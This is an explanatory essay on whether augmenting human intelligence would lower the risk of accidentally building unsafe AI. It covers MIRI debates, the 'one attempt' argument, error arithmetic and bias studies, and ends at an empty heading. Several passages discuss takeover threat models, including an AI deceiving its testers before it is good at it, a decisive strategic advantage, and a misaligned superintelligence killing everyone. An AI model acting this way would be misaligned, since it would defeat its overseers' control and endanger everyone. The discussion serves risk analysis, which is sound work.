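# Whether intelligence augmentation reduces the risk of accidental unsafe AI development

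## What counts as an accident and what counts as augmentation

Intelligence augmentation is any method that raises a person's ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck. Candidate methods include embryo selection, drugs and brain implants. Some writers on AI risk want augmentation to arrive before highly capable AI. They argue that people more intelligent than today's best researchers would be less likely to build a dangerous system by mistake.

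In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, asked whether the world needed smarter humans to build Friendly AI. The term meant a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. He considered the possibility that only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build one, while researchers with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unfriendly AI, given a few more decades, a lot of computing power and room for trial and error. Augmentation would then have to come first. Muehlhauser doubted that this was the case. He thought people in the 130 to 170 range could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and did not have to race against the easier task of building unfriendly AI. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a shortage of rationality and philosophical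 skill, and he was not confident that either improves with IQ beyond about 140.

A commenter replied that this framing was too binary. The commenter thought it mattered less whether a team can build Friendly AI than how often a team that thinks it has succeeded is right, and whether it would be right more often with an IQ of 200 than 150. The commenter agreed that ordinary researchers could probably build Friendly AI, but thought augmented researchers would be more likely to succeed on the first try, without missing a vital detail, and there may be only one try. Augmented researchers would also have a better chance, though not necessarily a good one, of noticing in time if something went badly wrong.

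Even if Muehlhauser's estimate is correct, it does not answer the commenter's question. A field that could reach a safe design within a century might approve several unsafe designs along the way. Teams of any ability can judge an unsafe design to be safe, an error called false acceptance. The share of accepted designs that are safe also depends on the share of candidate designs that were safe.

### Accidents and deliberate harm

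Serious harm from an AI system counts as an accident when the builders intended the system to be safe or believed they had it under control. The commenter had four kinds of accident in mind and expected augmented people to have fewer of each.

In the simplest accident, a team checks a flawed design, finds nothing wrong and switches it on, believing it to be friendly. A related accident involves self-improving AI, meaning AI that does the research that makes it or its successors more capable. A cautious team might design a system not to improve itself until the team is satisfied that it is friendly. The accident happens if the restriction fails or the team lifts it too early. What the team learned by inspecting the original system may then not hold for the improved one.

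The remaining cases involve systems with a restricted job. An oracle AI is meant only to answer questions, with no power to act in the world. Its builders can still lose control of it, for instance if people follow its advice without understanding what the effects will be. A narrow AI is capable in only one domain, such as hacking, but it can still do great damage if it escapes its operators' control. The line between narrow and general AI is blurred. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel treats generality as something that can increase gradually as systems handle a wider range of tasks, and he suggests that their independence and the length of time over which they act might increase gradually too.

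The commenter claimed only that augmented people would handle oracles and destructive narrow systems better, not that anyone should build them. However, greater intelligence would have to help in different ways with different kinds of accident. A flawed design gets through because somebody reasoned badly about whether it was safe. The operators of a hacking system may know exactly how dangerous it is and still lose control of it through a badly configured network or a skipped check. It is easier to see how greater intelligence would prevent bad reasoning than carelessness.

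The claim does not cover deliberate harm. The commenter accepted that very intelligent people might build an unfriendly AI on purpose, and said only that they would be less likely to build one by accident while trying to build a friendly one. Someone who steals a hacking system and uses it to attack a hospital is causing harm deliberately, and extra intelligence would make that person more dangerous.

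Recklessness is harder to classify. The head of a laboratory might put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and go ahead anyway, because a rival will otherwise build the system first. A resulting catastrophe would be an accident in the sense used here, since the laboratory wanted a safe system, even though the estimate may have been accurate. A more intelligent person with the same incentives could make the same choice, so augmentation would reduce this kind of accident only if it changed what people want or how they bargain with rivals.

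Self-deception is a different matter, because there the estimate itself is wrong. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay by someone who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), notes that most leaders of AI research do not want everyone to die. It argues that if they were sufficiently more intelligent, they would see what they were building and stop, much as someone who understands exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. The essay concedes that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but argues that this is harder with near and concrete dangers, and that understanding a danger makes it feel concrete. For example, a needle that has just been in an HIV-positive patient frightens anyone who knows how viruses spread. The essay supports this conjecture about psychology with such examples but no experiments. If it is right, some apparent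 recklessness is really misjudgement, and the claim about accidents covers more cases than it first appears to.

### Augmentation and the IQ scale

The 2013 exchange used IQ as shorthand for ability. Test publishers set the scale so that the average score is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. An IQ score therefore shows where a person ranks in a population, and the normal (bell-shaped) curve converts the score's distance from the average into a rarity.

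| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Share of people at or above this score, if the curve holds |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 150 | 3.3 | about 1 in 2,300 |
| 180 | 5.3 | about 1 in 21 million |
| 200 | 6.7 | about 1 in 76 billion |

Scores far above 150 are extrapolations. A publisher calibrates a test on a sample of perhaps two thousand people, of whom only about one would reach 150, so nobody can use the data to check what separates 170 from 180. Many tests also run out of difficult questions before that point, and different tests can give the same person different scores. An IQ of 200 is so rare that we would expect to find one person with that score in a population roughly nine times the world's present size. A phrase like "a team of IQ 200" is best read loosely, as "people far beyond the best researchers now alive".

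The same caution applies to gains. Because the scale ranks people, ten points near the average may not represent the same amount of ability as ten points near the top. Weak augmentation means a gain of a few points, which is what people hope to get from stimulants or better sleep. Strong augmentation means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 points. The commenter's comparison between IQ 150 and IQ 200 is therefore between a very able researcher today and the same researcher after a 50-point gain, the top of the strong range. No existing method produces strong augmentation in an adult, and we may learn little about it from evidence about weak augmentation.

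An augmented researcher is a human AI researcher whose own intelligence has been raised by such a method. People in these debates have sometimes stretched the word to cover external aids, such as a device that connects the brain to an encyclopaedia or does arithmetic like a calculator. An implant like this can count if it makes its owner better at thinking. A researcher who works with an AI assistant is in a separate category, because the assistant is itself an AI system whose safety somebody has to judge. If it is subtly wrong or badly aligned, its errors enter the judgement it was supposed to improve.

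Augmentation in this sense does not include better habits of reasoning, although the two may interact. Another participant in the 2013 discussion imagined a pill that raised everyone's IQ by 50 points. This participant thought the pill alone would not make the world more rational, but that people who had taken it would get more out of a course in rational thinking. On this view, augmentation increases how good a person's judgement can become, but something else has to improve the judgement itself. Muehlhauser questions whether gains above IQ 140 would increase even that potential.

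### Per-project risk and total risk

The commenter compared one team with another, but there may be several teams, and any of them could cause the accident. Per-project risk is the chance that a given project causes a catastrophe, while total risk is the chance that at least one project does.

Augmentation can reduce the risk from each project and still raise the total risk. Suppose that two laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent (one minus 0.9 times 0.9). If augmentation halves the risk at one laboratory, the total falls to 14.5 per cent. But if it halves the risk at every laboratory and also produces so many capable people that six laboratories reach the same stage instead of two, the total rises to about 26 per cent. These figures are invented, and real laboratories' risks would not be independent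 because they share methods and staff. The example shows only that such a rise is possible.

The least careful project can also matter more than the average one. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argued that if AI research is published and everyone can use the latest designs, the most careless person in the world will always be the first to exploit their full power, and so will set the pace for everyone else. Augmenting a careful laboratory's staff does nothing about a careless competitor unless the laboratory uses its advantage to finish first or to change the competitor's mind. Muehlhauser also worried about pace, because he expected powerful augmentation to spread widely and speed up science in general.

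### How the terms have aged

The term "Friendly AI" goes back at least to *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), from the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique, summarised the institute's view that an advanced AI would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and would try to reach the highest score. A "Friendly" function was one "reasonably harmonious with what humans want". Muehlhauser and Bostrom still used the term in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). Researchers now say "aligned" instead, and the meaning is close enough that the earlier arguments still apply.

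The picture of how people build AI has changed more. In October 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described its plan in a conversation published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He said civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness, so MIRI should do it. MIRI would start by gathering people who could map the theoretical problems to be solved, and finding the money to pay them. Muehlhauser's list of those problems included how an AI could keep its goals stable while it rewrote itself. The hope was for a design that its makers could understand from first principles and, ideally, prove correct.

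Developers today train large general models on enormous amounts of data, shape their behaviour with further training and test them before release. Nobody proves the result correct, and there is no written utility function to inspect. False acceptance now resembles misreading test results more than missing a hole in a proof. One critic of MIRI already thought in 2013 that proof was the wrong standard. He pointed out that very few computer security systems are provably secure, that those few rest on assumptions that do not always hold, and that engineers make progress by collecting known attacks and designing against them.

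Proofs require the kind of reasoning in which exceptional mathematicians excel. Progress in training also depends on computing power and repeated experiments, and a more intelligent researcher still has to wait for an experiment to finish. Muehlhauser expected augmentation to increase the role of designers' understanding relative to hardware and accumulated knowledge, though probably not by enough to settle the outcome. The shift to large trained models has tended to reduce that role. Researchers still need intelligence to choose tests and see what those tests failed to cover, but the shift weakens any simple inference from higher IQ to safer AI.

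### Earlier arguments for augmentation first

In 2009 a writer known as Roko proposed cognitive enhancement as a way to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. He drew on Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, who argued that enhancing one person also benefits others, through fewer harmful errors, better government and more good ideas. Critics replied that intelligence also makes people better at research that could destroy the world. One thought that well-intentioned, moderately intelligent people were the most likely to cause accidents with AI and biotechnology. If so, having more such people would increase the danger.

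Supporters answered with the reversal test, devised by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Anyone who thinks that more intelligence would be harmful should say whether less would be better. If neither would be an improvement, the present level must be the best one, which would be a remarkable coincidence without some special reason. *HIA and X-risk part 1* applies the same argument to AI risk and acknowledges that it is not a proof. The argument's weak point is the premise that a less intelligent humanity would be no safer. Someone who believes that slower progress leaves more time to make AI safe can reject that premise, and so doesn't have to claim that the present level happens to be the best.

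Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, sharpened the argument in 2011. He supposed that building a superintelligent AI of any kind requires a minimum level of intelligence, and that building a friendly one has its own minimum. Humans seemed to him barely intelligent enough to build an unfriendly one, and it would be surprising if the two thresholds coincided. The risk of an accidental unfriendly AI should therefore follow an inverted U as the builders' intelligence increases, starting low for those who cannot make anything powerful, rising for those who can make it but cannot make it safe, and falling again for those who can do both. He favoured investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce more people with IQs around 180, and trying to delay major AI projects until those people had grown up.

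Under the inverted U, augmentation can do harm as well as good. A small gain could move a group from harmless to dangerous, where a large gain would have moved it past the peak. Whether augmentation helps then depends on where today's researchers are on the curve. Dai placed them near the peak, but said this was an intuition.

Yudkowsky at first resisted the strategy, arguing that waiting for augmented humans could be fatal if AI turned out to be naturally easier than augmentation. Dai replied that if unfriendly AI and augmentation were about equally hard and Friendly AI much harder, work on Friendly AI could do damage by drawing effort away from augmentation and making unfriendly AI more likely to come first. Yudkowsky has since moved much closer to Dai's view. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he now presents augmentation as a main way out, or the main one, provided the world first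 manages to delay advanced AI for some time.

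## A team that must judge its own design before a single attempt

Yudkowsky's fullest case for augmentation is in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. One page of the supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, starts from the premise that a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would kill everyone. A team building a superintelligence would therefore have only one attempt, and would have to judge beforehand whether its design was safe. Most scientists can learn from failed attempts, and they often cling to a favourite theory until experiments have contradicted it many times. This does little harm because one scientist's mistake doesn't wipe out humanity.

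Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that the team's own confidence would be a poor guide. They think people are nowhere near solving alignment, though they don't consider it impossible, and that at the present level of human ability, believing one has a solution is only weakly correlated with having one. They also think people could not hand the problem to an AI, because an AI clever enough to solve it would be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.

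However, Yudkowsky and Soares regard overconfidence as a weakness of present-day humans that smarter people might overcome. People one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, or looking only for evidence on their own side, and correct for it. The two writers imagine such people reaching a point where "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed". Even then, a large number of them would need years or decades, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development halted first.

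Yudkowsky and Soares describe the reliability of augmented people in two ways. In the first, a team succeeds whenever it expects to, so it never approves an unsafe design. In the second, people still make plenty of mistakes but are not overconfident or underconfident on average. Such a team is calibrated, so when it gives designs a 70 per cent chance of being safe, about 70 per cent of them are. Calibration is a much weaker requirement than infallibility, but it could be enough to prevent an accident, because a calibrated team knows when its methods of checking are weak and can refuse to run anything.

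### The alchemists and Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with alchemy. Knowing how to turn lead into gold should feel different from merely thinking one knows, but alchemists could not tell the two apart and reliably fooled themselves. (The real method is to remove three protons from each lead nucleus. The supplement mistakenly mentions neutrons.)

The example of alchemy shows that a whole community of researchers can be confident and wrong for centuries, but not that greater intelligence would have helped. Isaac Newton, a peer of Einstein and von Neumann if anyone is, spent decades on alchemy. Alchemy ended because chemists gradually developed better experiments and theory, which students of ordinary ability could then learn. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they are asking for people beyond Newton's level, but the history of alchemy contains no evidence about such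 people.

Their other example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He worked it out by thinking hard about faint evidence, long before engineers could see satellite clocks drifting from clocks on the ground. So at least one person has reached a correct theory before the evidence for it became obvious.

This is better evidence about inventing theories than about checking them. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published an earlier version with the wrong equations, and Einstein defended it for about two years before he replaced it. If asked in 1914, he would probably have said confidently, and wrongly, that he had solved the problem. We also remember Einstein because he turned out to be right. Nobody keeps a list of equally confident people whose theories failed, so we cannot tell from his case how often that kind of confidence is justified. Experiments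 on intelligence and bias, covered in the next section, are a better test than either story.

### How often an approved design is safe

The argument becomes clearer with some arithmetic. Let p be the share of candidate designs that are safe, s the chance that the team accepts a safe design, and f the chance that it accepts an unsafe one, which is the rate of false acceptance. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that an accepted design is safe is:

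P(safe given accepted) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a team considers 1,000 designs, of which 10 are safe. It accepts 9 of the safe designs (90 per cent) and 99 of the unsafe ones (10 per cent). Only 9 of the 108 accepted designs, or about 8 per cent, are safe, even though the team judges 90 per cent of all designs correctly. The starting numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values.

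| Safe candidates (p) | Safe designs accepted (s) | Unsafe designs accepted (f) | Accepted designs that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1% | 99% |

Never rejecting a safe design hardly improves the result. Cutting false acceptance from 0.1 to 0.001 improves it enormously, and so does proposing better designs in the first place. We can see how the gains combine by writing the formula as odds:

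odds that an accepted design is safe = p/(1 − p) × s/f

The term p/(1 − p) depends on how good the team is at inventing, and s/f depends on how good it is at checking. With the numbers in the table, better checking multiplies the odds by 100 and better inventing multiplies them by 11. Augmentation could produce either gain without the other. A brilliant inventor who judges his own work poorly would raise p but leave f unchanged.

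Careful checking also takes time. A team with f at 0.1 accepts about one design in nine, while a team with f at 0.001 accepts about one in a hundred and so needs roughly eleven times as many candidates to find one to run. This is only a delay if the team has no rival, but in a race the careless team usually finishes first, which may be why Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect augmented researchers to win one.

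The formula also shows why calibration matters. A team in the first row of the table that treats its approval as proof will go ahead and risk an accident. A calibrated team would know that the design it approved had only an 8 per cent chance of being safe, and would not go ahead.

### Whether there is only one attempt

Another page of the supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, defends the premise that the team gets one attempt. Researchers have to align an AI before it can kill them, and the alignment has to hold once it can. They can run as many tests as they like beforehand, but those tests cannot reproduce the later condition, which is the one that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to find out how he would behave as dictator of the country. In the town, he knows his neighbours can still overpower him.

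Researchers could try to deceive a weaker AI into believing it had a real chance to take over. But an AI they can fool is different from one they can't, and its successors may differ more. Any inference from the weaker AI to stronger ones depends on an untested theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable. For comparison, the supplement describes a hypothetical in which aliens will make Earth rich if it completes a delivery to another star, and destroy it if it fails. Physicists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have many successful predictions and only a few anomalies, such as a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They would still fail, because Newton's laws break down close to the speed of light.

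In May 2026 Yudkowsky restated the argument using space probes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The engineers of the Viking 1 Mars lander had planned for mistakes by letting its software be updated by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. NASA lost contact with a later probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked into its pipes during an eleven-month flight, which no ground test had reproduced. NASA's engineers understood the physics of their probe far better than anyone understands the inside of a current AI. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed first time, but only when they have strong theories to work from.

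Several alignment researchers had already objected to this framing, and a commenter collected their remarks in the discussion of *Irretrievability*. Paul Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks pointed out that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to correct the problem. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) tied the idea to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity.

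Yudkowsky doubts that people can learn enough from weaker systems, though he does not deny that they can learn something. A reply quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that gradual progress does not remove the problem, because lessons from failures that people survive must still apply to failures that they don't. The disagreement is therefore about how much people can learn, as one participant in the 2026 discussion observed, and historical analogies cannot settle it. Suppose that tests on weaker systems expose nine in ten of the unsafe designs that the team would otherwise have approved. The false acceptance rate then falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the chance that an accepted design is safe rises from 8 per cent to about 48 per cent without anyone becoming more intelligent. If the tests expose only half of those unsafe designs, the chance rises to 15 per cent.

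*HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that extra intelligence would help safety more than it would add to the danger. People trying to build a powerful AI of any kind can fail many times and learn from each failure, while people trying to build a safe one may have a single chance and must rely on theory and foresight, where intelligence matters most. This overstates the contrast, because safety researchers can study the same harmless failures. But it seems right that intelligence is most valuable for the dangers that tests cannot reveal. In the Mercury example, astronomers had noticed the discrepancy for decades, but it took an Einstein to explain it. This argument for augmentation is therefore weaker the more that tests can reveal.

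Another commenter pointed out that humanity might face a series of dangerous, irreversible decisions, each unlike the last. A team with a 90 per cent chance of getting each decision right has only a 73 per cent chance of getting three in a row right.

### Mistakes that a team shares

A team might try to reduce false acceptance by having several people check each design. Suppose two reviewers each accept 10 per cent of unsafe designs and 90 per cent of safe ones, and the team runs a design only if both approve. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept an unsafe design only 1 per cent of the time, and the chance that an accepted design is safe rises from 8 per cent with one reviewer to 45 per cent with two. If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 8 per cent.

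Most teams would fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5 per cent of unsafe designs have a flaw that nobody trained in the field can see. Then the team will accept at least 5 per cent of unsafe designs, however many reviewers it adds, and the chance that an accepted design is safe cannot rise above about 17 per cent.

A participant in a 2012 discussion, *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, suggested as a model the way publishers estimate how many errors are left in a book. Two proofreaders read the same text separately. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are the same, the usual estimate is 25 errors in total. The proofreaders have found 23 between them, so about two remain. But the estimate assumes that their chances of catching any given error are independent. If both tend to miss the same difficult errors, their lists will overlap heavily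 and the estimate will be too low.

Software engineers have tested the assumption. Another participant quoted Les Hatton's *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?* (1997), which describes a well-known experiment where programmers working separately tended to make certain kinds of mistake in common. Hatton nevertheless concluded from data on existing systems that several average versions with a voting system were significantly more reliable than one exceptionally good version. If that holds for judgements about AI, several ordinary teams could be safer than one augmented team. But programmers can usually see when their software has failed, while reviewers of an untried AI would have to agree on what counts as a failure before they had seen one.

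Augmentation could make shared mistakes more likely. The first strongly augmented people might all have gone through the same procedure and learned AI safety from the same few teachers. They might also trust one another's judgement more than outsiders', and an outsider would find it hard to win an argument with them even when the outsider was right. But more intelligent reviewers might think of a wider range of objections. Nobody can yet observe a group of such people, so we do not know which effect would be stronger. A project could guard against shared mistakes by having people with different training, some of them not augmented, try to break each design.

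### Choosing harder projects

The calculations so far have treated p as fixed, but it depends on what the team chooses to build. Suppose augmentation cuts the false acceptance rate from 0.1 to 0.01, and the team responds by attempting a more powerful system, for which only one candidate in a thousand is safe. The chance that an accepted design is safe is still about 8 per cent, the same as before augmentation, and a failure could do more damage.

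In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky argues that good engineers avoid this trap, and that they succeed in unforgiving fields largely because they attempt only what they understand well. An aerospace engineer asked to use NASA's methods to design a contagious virus that reverses ageing would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of how such a virus would work. By the same reasoning, nobody with this wisdom would try to build a superintelligence with today's methods. Yudkowsky thinks the people who run AI companies have their jobs partly because they lack it.

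His explanation creates a difficulty for augmentation. If the field selects leaders who are willing to go ahead, it can do the same among augmented people, because the cautious ones would decline and someone bolder would take the job. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, in which part 1's author collects arguments against augmentation, raises a related worry. Very intelligent people may be especially drawn to ambitious technical puzzles they can work on alone, which are common in research towards general AI. He offers this as a guess, and says he does not believe many of the essay's arguments as stated. The worry is plausible, but it depends on what people enjoy, which could change if other fields offered them equally good problems.

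Whether a more able team takes on too much depends mainly on whether its self-knowledge improves along with its technical skill. Yudkowsky and Soares hope both would improve together. If technical skill improves faster, the team can end up less safe than before.

### Sanity and philosophical skill

Wei Dai raised the problem of self-knowledge in 2012, when he asked *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* Some people at the Singularity Institute thought it was too early to say whether Friendly AI was feasible, and wanted a serious investigation before anyone decided to continue or give up. Dai replied that the investigation would itself be risky unless the investigators were highly rational. They might overestimate their own abilities, hate to waste all the theory they had developed, or become attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers. If most of the team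 decided to stop, the others could leave and start their own projects, taking dangerous knowledge with them.

One respondent saw a tension in choosing the team, because people who understand Friendly AI deeply may not be indifferent to being Friendly AI researchers, and suggested that the people who judge feasibility need not be the ones who build the system. Another distinguished between how well people reason at their best, how well they reason on average, and how often and how badly they lapse. The lapses may matter most in dangerous research. A researcher who is perfectly rational 99 per cent of the time but occasionally flies into a rage could be more dangerous than a steadier colleague who is slightly less rational on average.

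This distinction matters for augmentation because an IQ test measures how well people reason when they concentrate for an hour or two, and reveals little about their lapses over a project lasting decades. *HIA and X-risk part 2* leaves emotional regulation and conscientiousness out of its definition of intelligence, and several of the faults that worried Dai at least partly involve those traits. Someone can understand that money already spent is no reason to continue and still be unable to abandon ten years of work.

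Other respondents favored institutional safeguards. A group that writes software for NASA employs testers who have a partly hostile relationship with the programmers. Cryptographers choose standard algorithms by inviting dozens of teams to submit designs and attack one another's. These arrangements reduce the chance of accepting a flawed design without making anyone more intelligent, so they are an alternative to augmentation, though an augmented team could also use them. Muehlhauser said that he had no special insight into the question and that MIRI was still years away from recruiting a Friendly AI team. Dai objected that every safeguard proposed so far would at least double the resources required and would slow a careful project relative to people who didn't care about safety.

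Dai returned to the question in 2013 in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (FAI is short for Friendly AI). Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with MIRI, had argued that one of the main reasons to have a small team was that it could abandon a design it couldn't show was safe. Dai doubted that any team could meet that standard, because every design would rest on philosophical assumptions, for example about what is good for people, and philosophers have fully settled almost none of their major problems.

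In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky said that other philosophers thought so differently from him that their failures told him little about his own chances. Dai answered that he was afraid of Yudkowsky solving these problems incorrectly and believing his solutions were correct, not of him failing to solve them. Dai also named ideas such as Bayesian decision theory, whose inventors had missed problems that others found later. Dai's position seems stronger here, because an overconfident person would also feel unlike the people who had failed. His position is harder to defend against another participant, who argued that a team might not have to settle these questions because it could build an AI that left people in control and able to keep thinking. In that case more designs would be safe than Dai supposed, although the team would still have to judge correctly whether people were in control.

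Muehlhauser thought rationality and philosophical skill were in short supply, not IQ. He knew too many people with high IQs who would be pleased with an AI that maximised Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a given pattern. Random noise scores very highly, so such an AI might fill the universe with something close to static. A team that shared this goal could check its design perfectly and still approve a catastrophe, because it would be checking against the wrong standard. Muehlhauser also cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how IQ and rationality can differ. As evidence on the other side, he took it as a good sign that atheism becomes more common above an IQ of 140, but this evidence was weak because, as a commenter pointed out, his source had compared eminent scientists with ordinary ones and had not measured IQ.

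*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* agrees with Muehlhauser that philosophy is a bottleneck but reaches the opposite conclusion about augmentation. It argues that safe AI probably depends on solving philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in the few decades available, and that better brains can improve wisdom and judgement as well as speed and memory. It therefore aims for many people with IQs of about 205, seven standard deviations above average.

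However, nobody has a good test of philosophical skill at any level, which is a practical problem as well as a gap in the evidence. *HIA and X-risk part 2* accepts that people can raise only what they can measure, which in practice means IQ. Augmentation would then improve philosophical judgement only to the extent that it correlates with IQ, a link Muehlhauser doubted.

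## Evidence on whether intelligence prevents serious error

Psychologists cannot yet test philosophical skill, but they have measured many other kinds of judgement and compared them with intelligence. They usually report the relationship as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 whose square gives the share of variation in one measure associated with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.2 therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation, and 0.7 for about half. Nuclear weapons work provides a different kind of evidence, because some of the ablest scientists of their time did it and their mistakes could kill people.

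### Biases in judgement

A team that has to judge its own design needs to notice its own biases. *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) reports two studies of the bias blind spot, the tendency to think that other people are more biased than oneself. The psychologists described well-known biases to students (482 in the first study) and asked them how prone they and the average student were to each one. The students thought they were less prone than average. Those with higher test scores had slightly larger blind spots, and students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

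A *New Yorker* article about the study claimed that intelligent people are more susceptible to bias in general. A commenter in the online discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* pointed out that the paper's main claim was narrower, that cognitive ability does not shrink the blind spot.

West's team relied on students' self-reported admissions-test scores. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested ability directly with eight or ten reasoning puzzles. They ran two online experiments, with 653 and 404 American and Canadian adults, and in both, people with higher ability tended to have a larger blind spot (a correlation of 0.20). The second experiment also measured six biases.

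| Bias | The mistake | Smaller among people with higher scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | Accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable | Yes |
| Outcome bias | Judging a decision by how it turned out | Yes |
| Anchoring | Letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it | Yes, though Stanovich and West found no link in 2008 |
| Conjunction fallacy | Thinking two things together are more likely than one of them alone | No clear difference |
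| Self-serving bias | Taking credit for successes and blaming circumstances for failures | No clear difference |
| Halo effect | Letting one good or bad trait colour the judgement of others | No clear difference |

Some of this evidence is encouraging for augmentation, because belief bias and outcome bias both fell as ability rose. A reviewer shows belief bias by approving a bad safety argument because they are already convinced the design is safe. A laboratory shows outcome bias if it takes a risk, gets away with it and concludes that the risk was small.

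Mandel and colleagues tested whether intelligent people have larger blind spots because they are in fact less biased and know it. For the three biases that fell with ability, people's actual bias did not explain the link. They favoured the explanation that participants rate the average person as biased because experimenters introduce each bias as something people in general have, but tell participants nothing about themselves. In the first experiment, about 74 per cent of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, and about 50 per cent rated themselves above it.

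The link between ability and the blind spot was also inconsistent. In the first experiment, people with higher scores rated themselves as less biased, while in the second they rated others as more biased and themselves about the same. An earlier study by Scopelliti and colleagues, which used students' self-reported scores, found no link with verbal ability and a slightly smaller blind spot among those better at mathematics. Overall, there is little evidence that intelligence removes the blind spot, and the evidence that it makes the blind spot worse is weak.

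*The Rationality Quotient* (2016), by Stanovich, West and Toplak, describes a long battery of tests of rational thinking on which total scores correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. By this measure, people with high IQs are on average considerably more rational than other people, and their failures of rationality occur in particular areas. This complicates Stanovich's decades-old argument that intelligence tests miss much of what makes people rational.

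The most worrying of these for AI safety is myside bias, the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of one's own side. In a review written with two colleagues, Stanovich (2013) concluded that the size of this bias is barely related to intelligence. In one task, people listed more arguments for their own position than against it, and more able people did so to the same degree. In another, researchers told American students about a vehicle that was unusually likely to kill people in other cars. About 78 per cent wanted to ban it from American roads when it was German, but only about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it when it was a Ford. Students with higher test scores were no less biased.

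Belief bias shrinks with intelligence but myside bias does not, although both involve favouring conclusions one already likes. The difference may lie in the instructions. Researchers testing for belief bias usually tell people to ignore whether the conclusion is true and judge only whether it follows, whereas most tests of myside bias include no such instruction. Stanovich's general explanation is that intelligence helps people reason carefully once they know they need to, but does much less to help them notice the need. If he is right, an augmented team would still benefit from rules about when to distrust its own reasoning.

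### Whether ability can make bias worse

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues have gone further and argued that ability can increase bias. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2017, they gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy and a table of invented results. For some participants the table described a trial of a skin cream:

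| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Dan Kahan's team showed participants a table of made-up results from a trial of a skin cream. The largest number, 223, was the count of patients who used the cream and improved, so many participants concluded that it worked. But 75 per cent of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't use it. More numerate participants were better at seeing this. Other participants saw the same kind of table, labelled as data on whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns affected crime. Partisans were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the more numerate. Kahan's team concluded that numerate people check the figures when the obvious reading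 is unwelcome, and otherwise accept it.

The later evidence is mixed. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment about immigration policy with 746 Western Europeans. They reported reproducing the basic effect, but did not find that highly numerate people were more polarised. Persson and colleagues' larger study, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), for which they chose the analysis before seeing the results, did not reproduce the finding that motivated reasoning increases with numeracy. Not every reported failure to replicate carries the same weight. *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, from Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, examined whether the results of another reportedly failed replication differed statistically from the original.

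Kahan's claim that ability makes bias worse is therefore doubtful, but Persson's result does not show that numerate people are less biased. This leaves roughly Stanovich's view, that intelligence makes little difference either way when people care which answer is right. People who have spent years on an AI design, and whose company needs to sell it, care a great deal whether it is judged safe.

### Accidents in ordinary life

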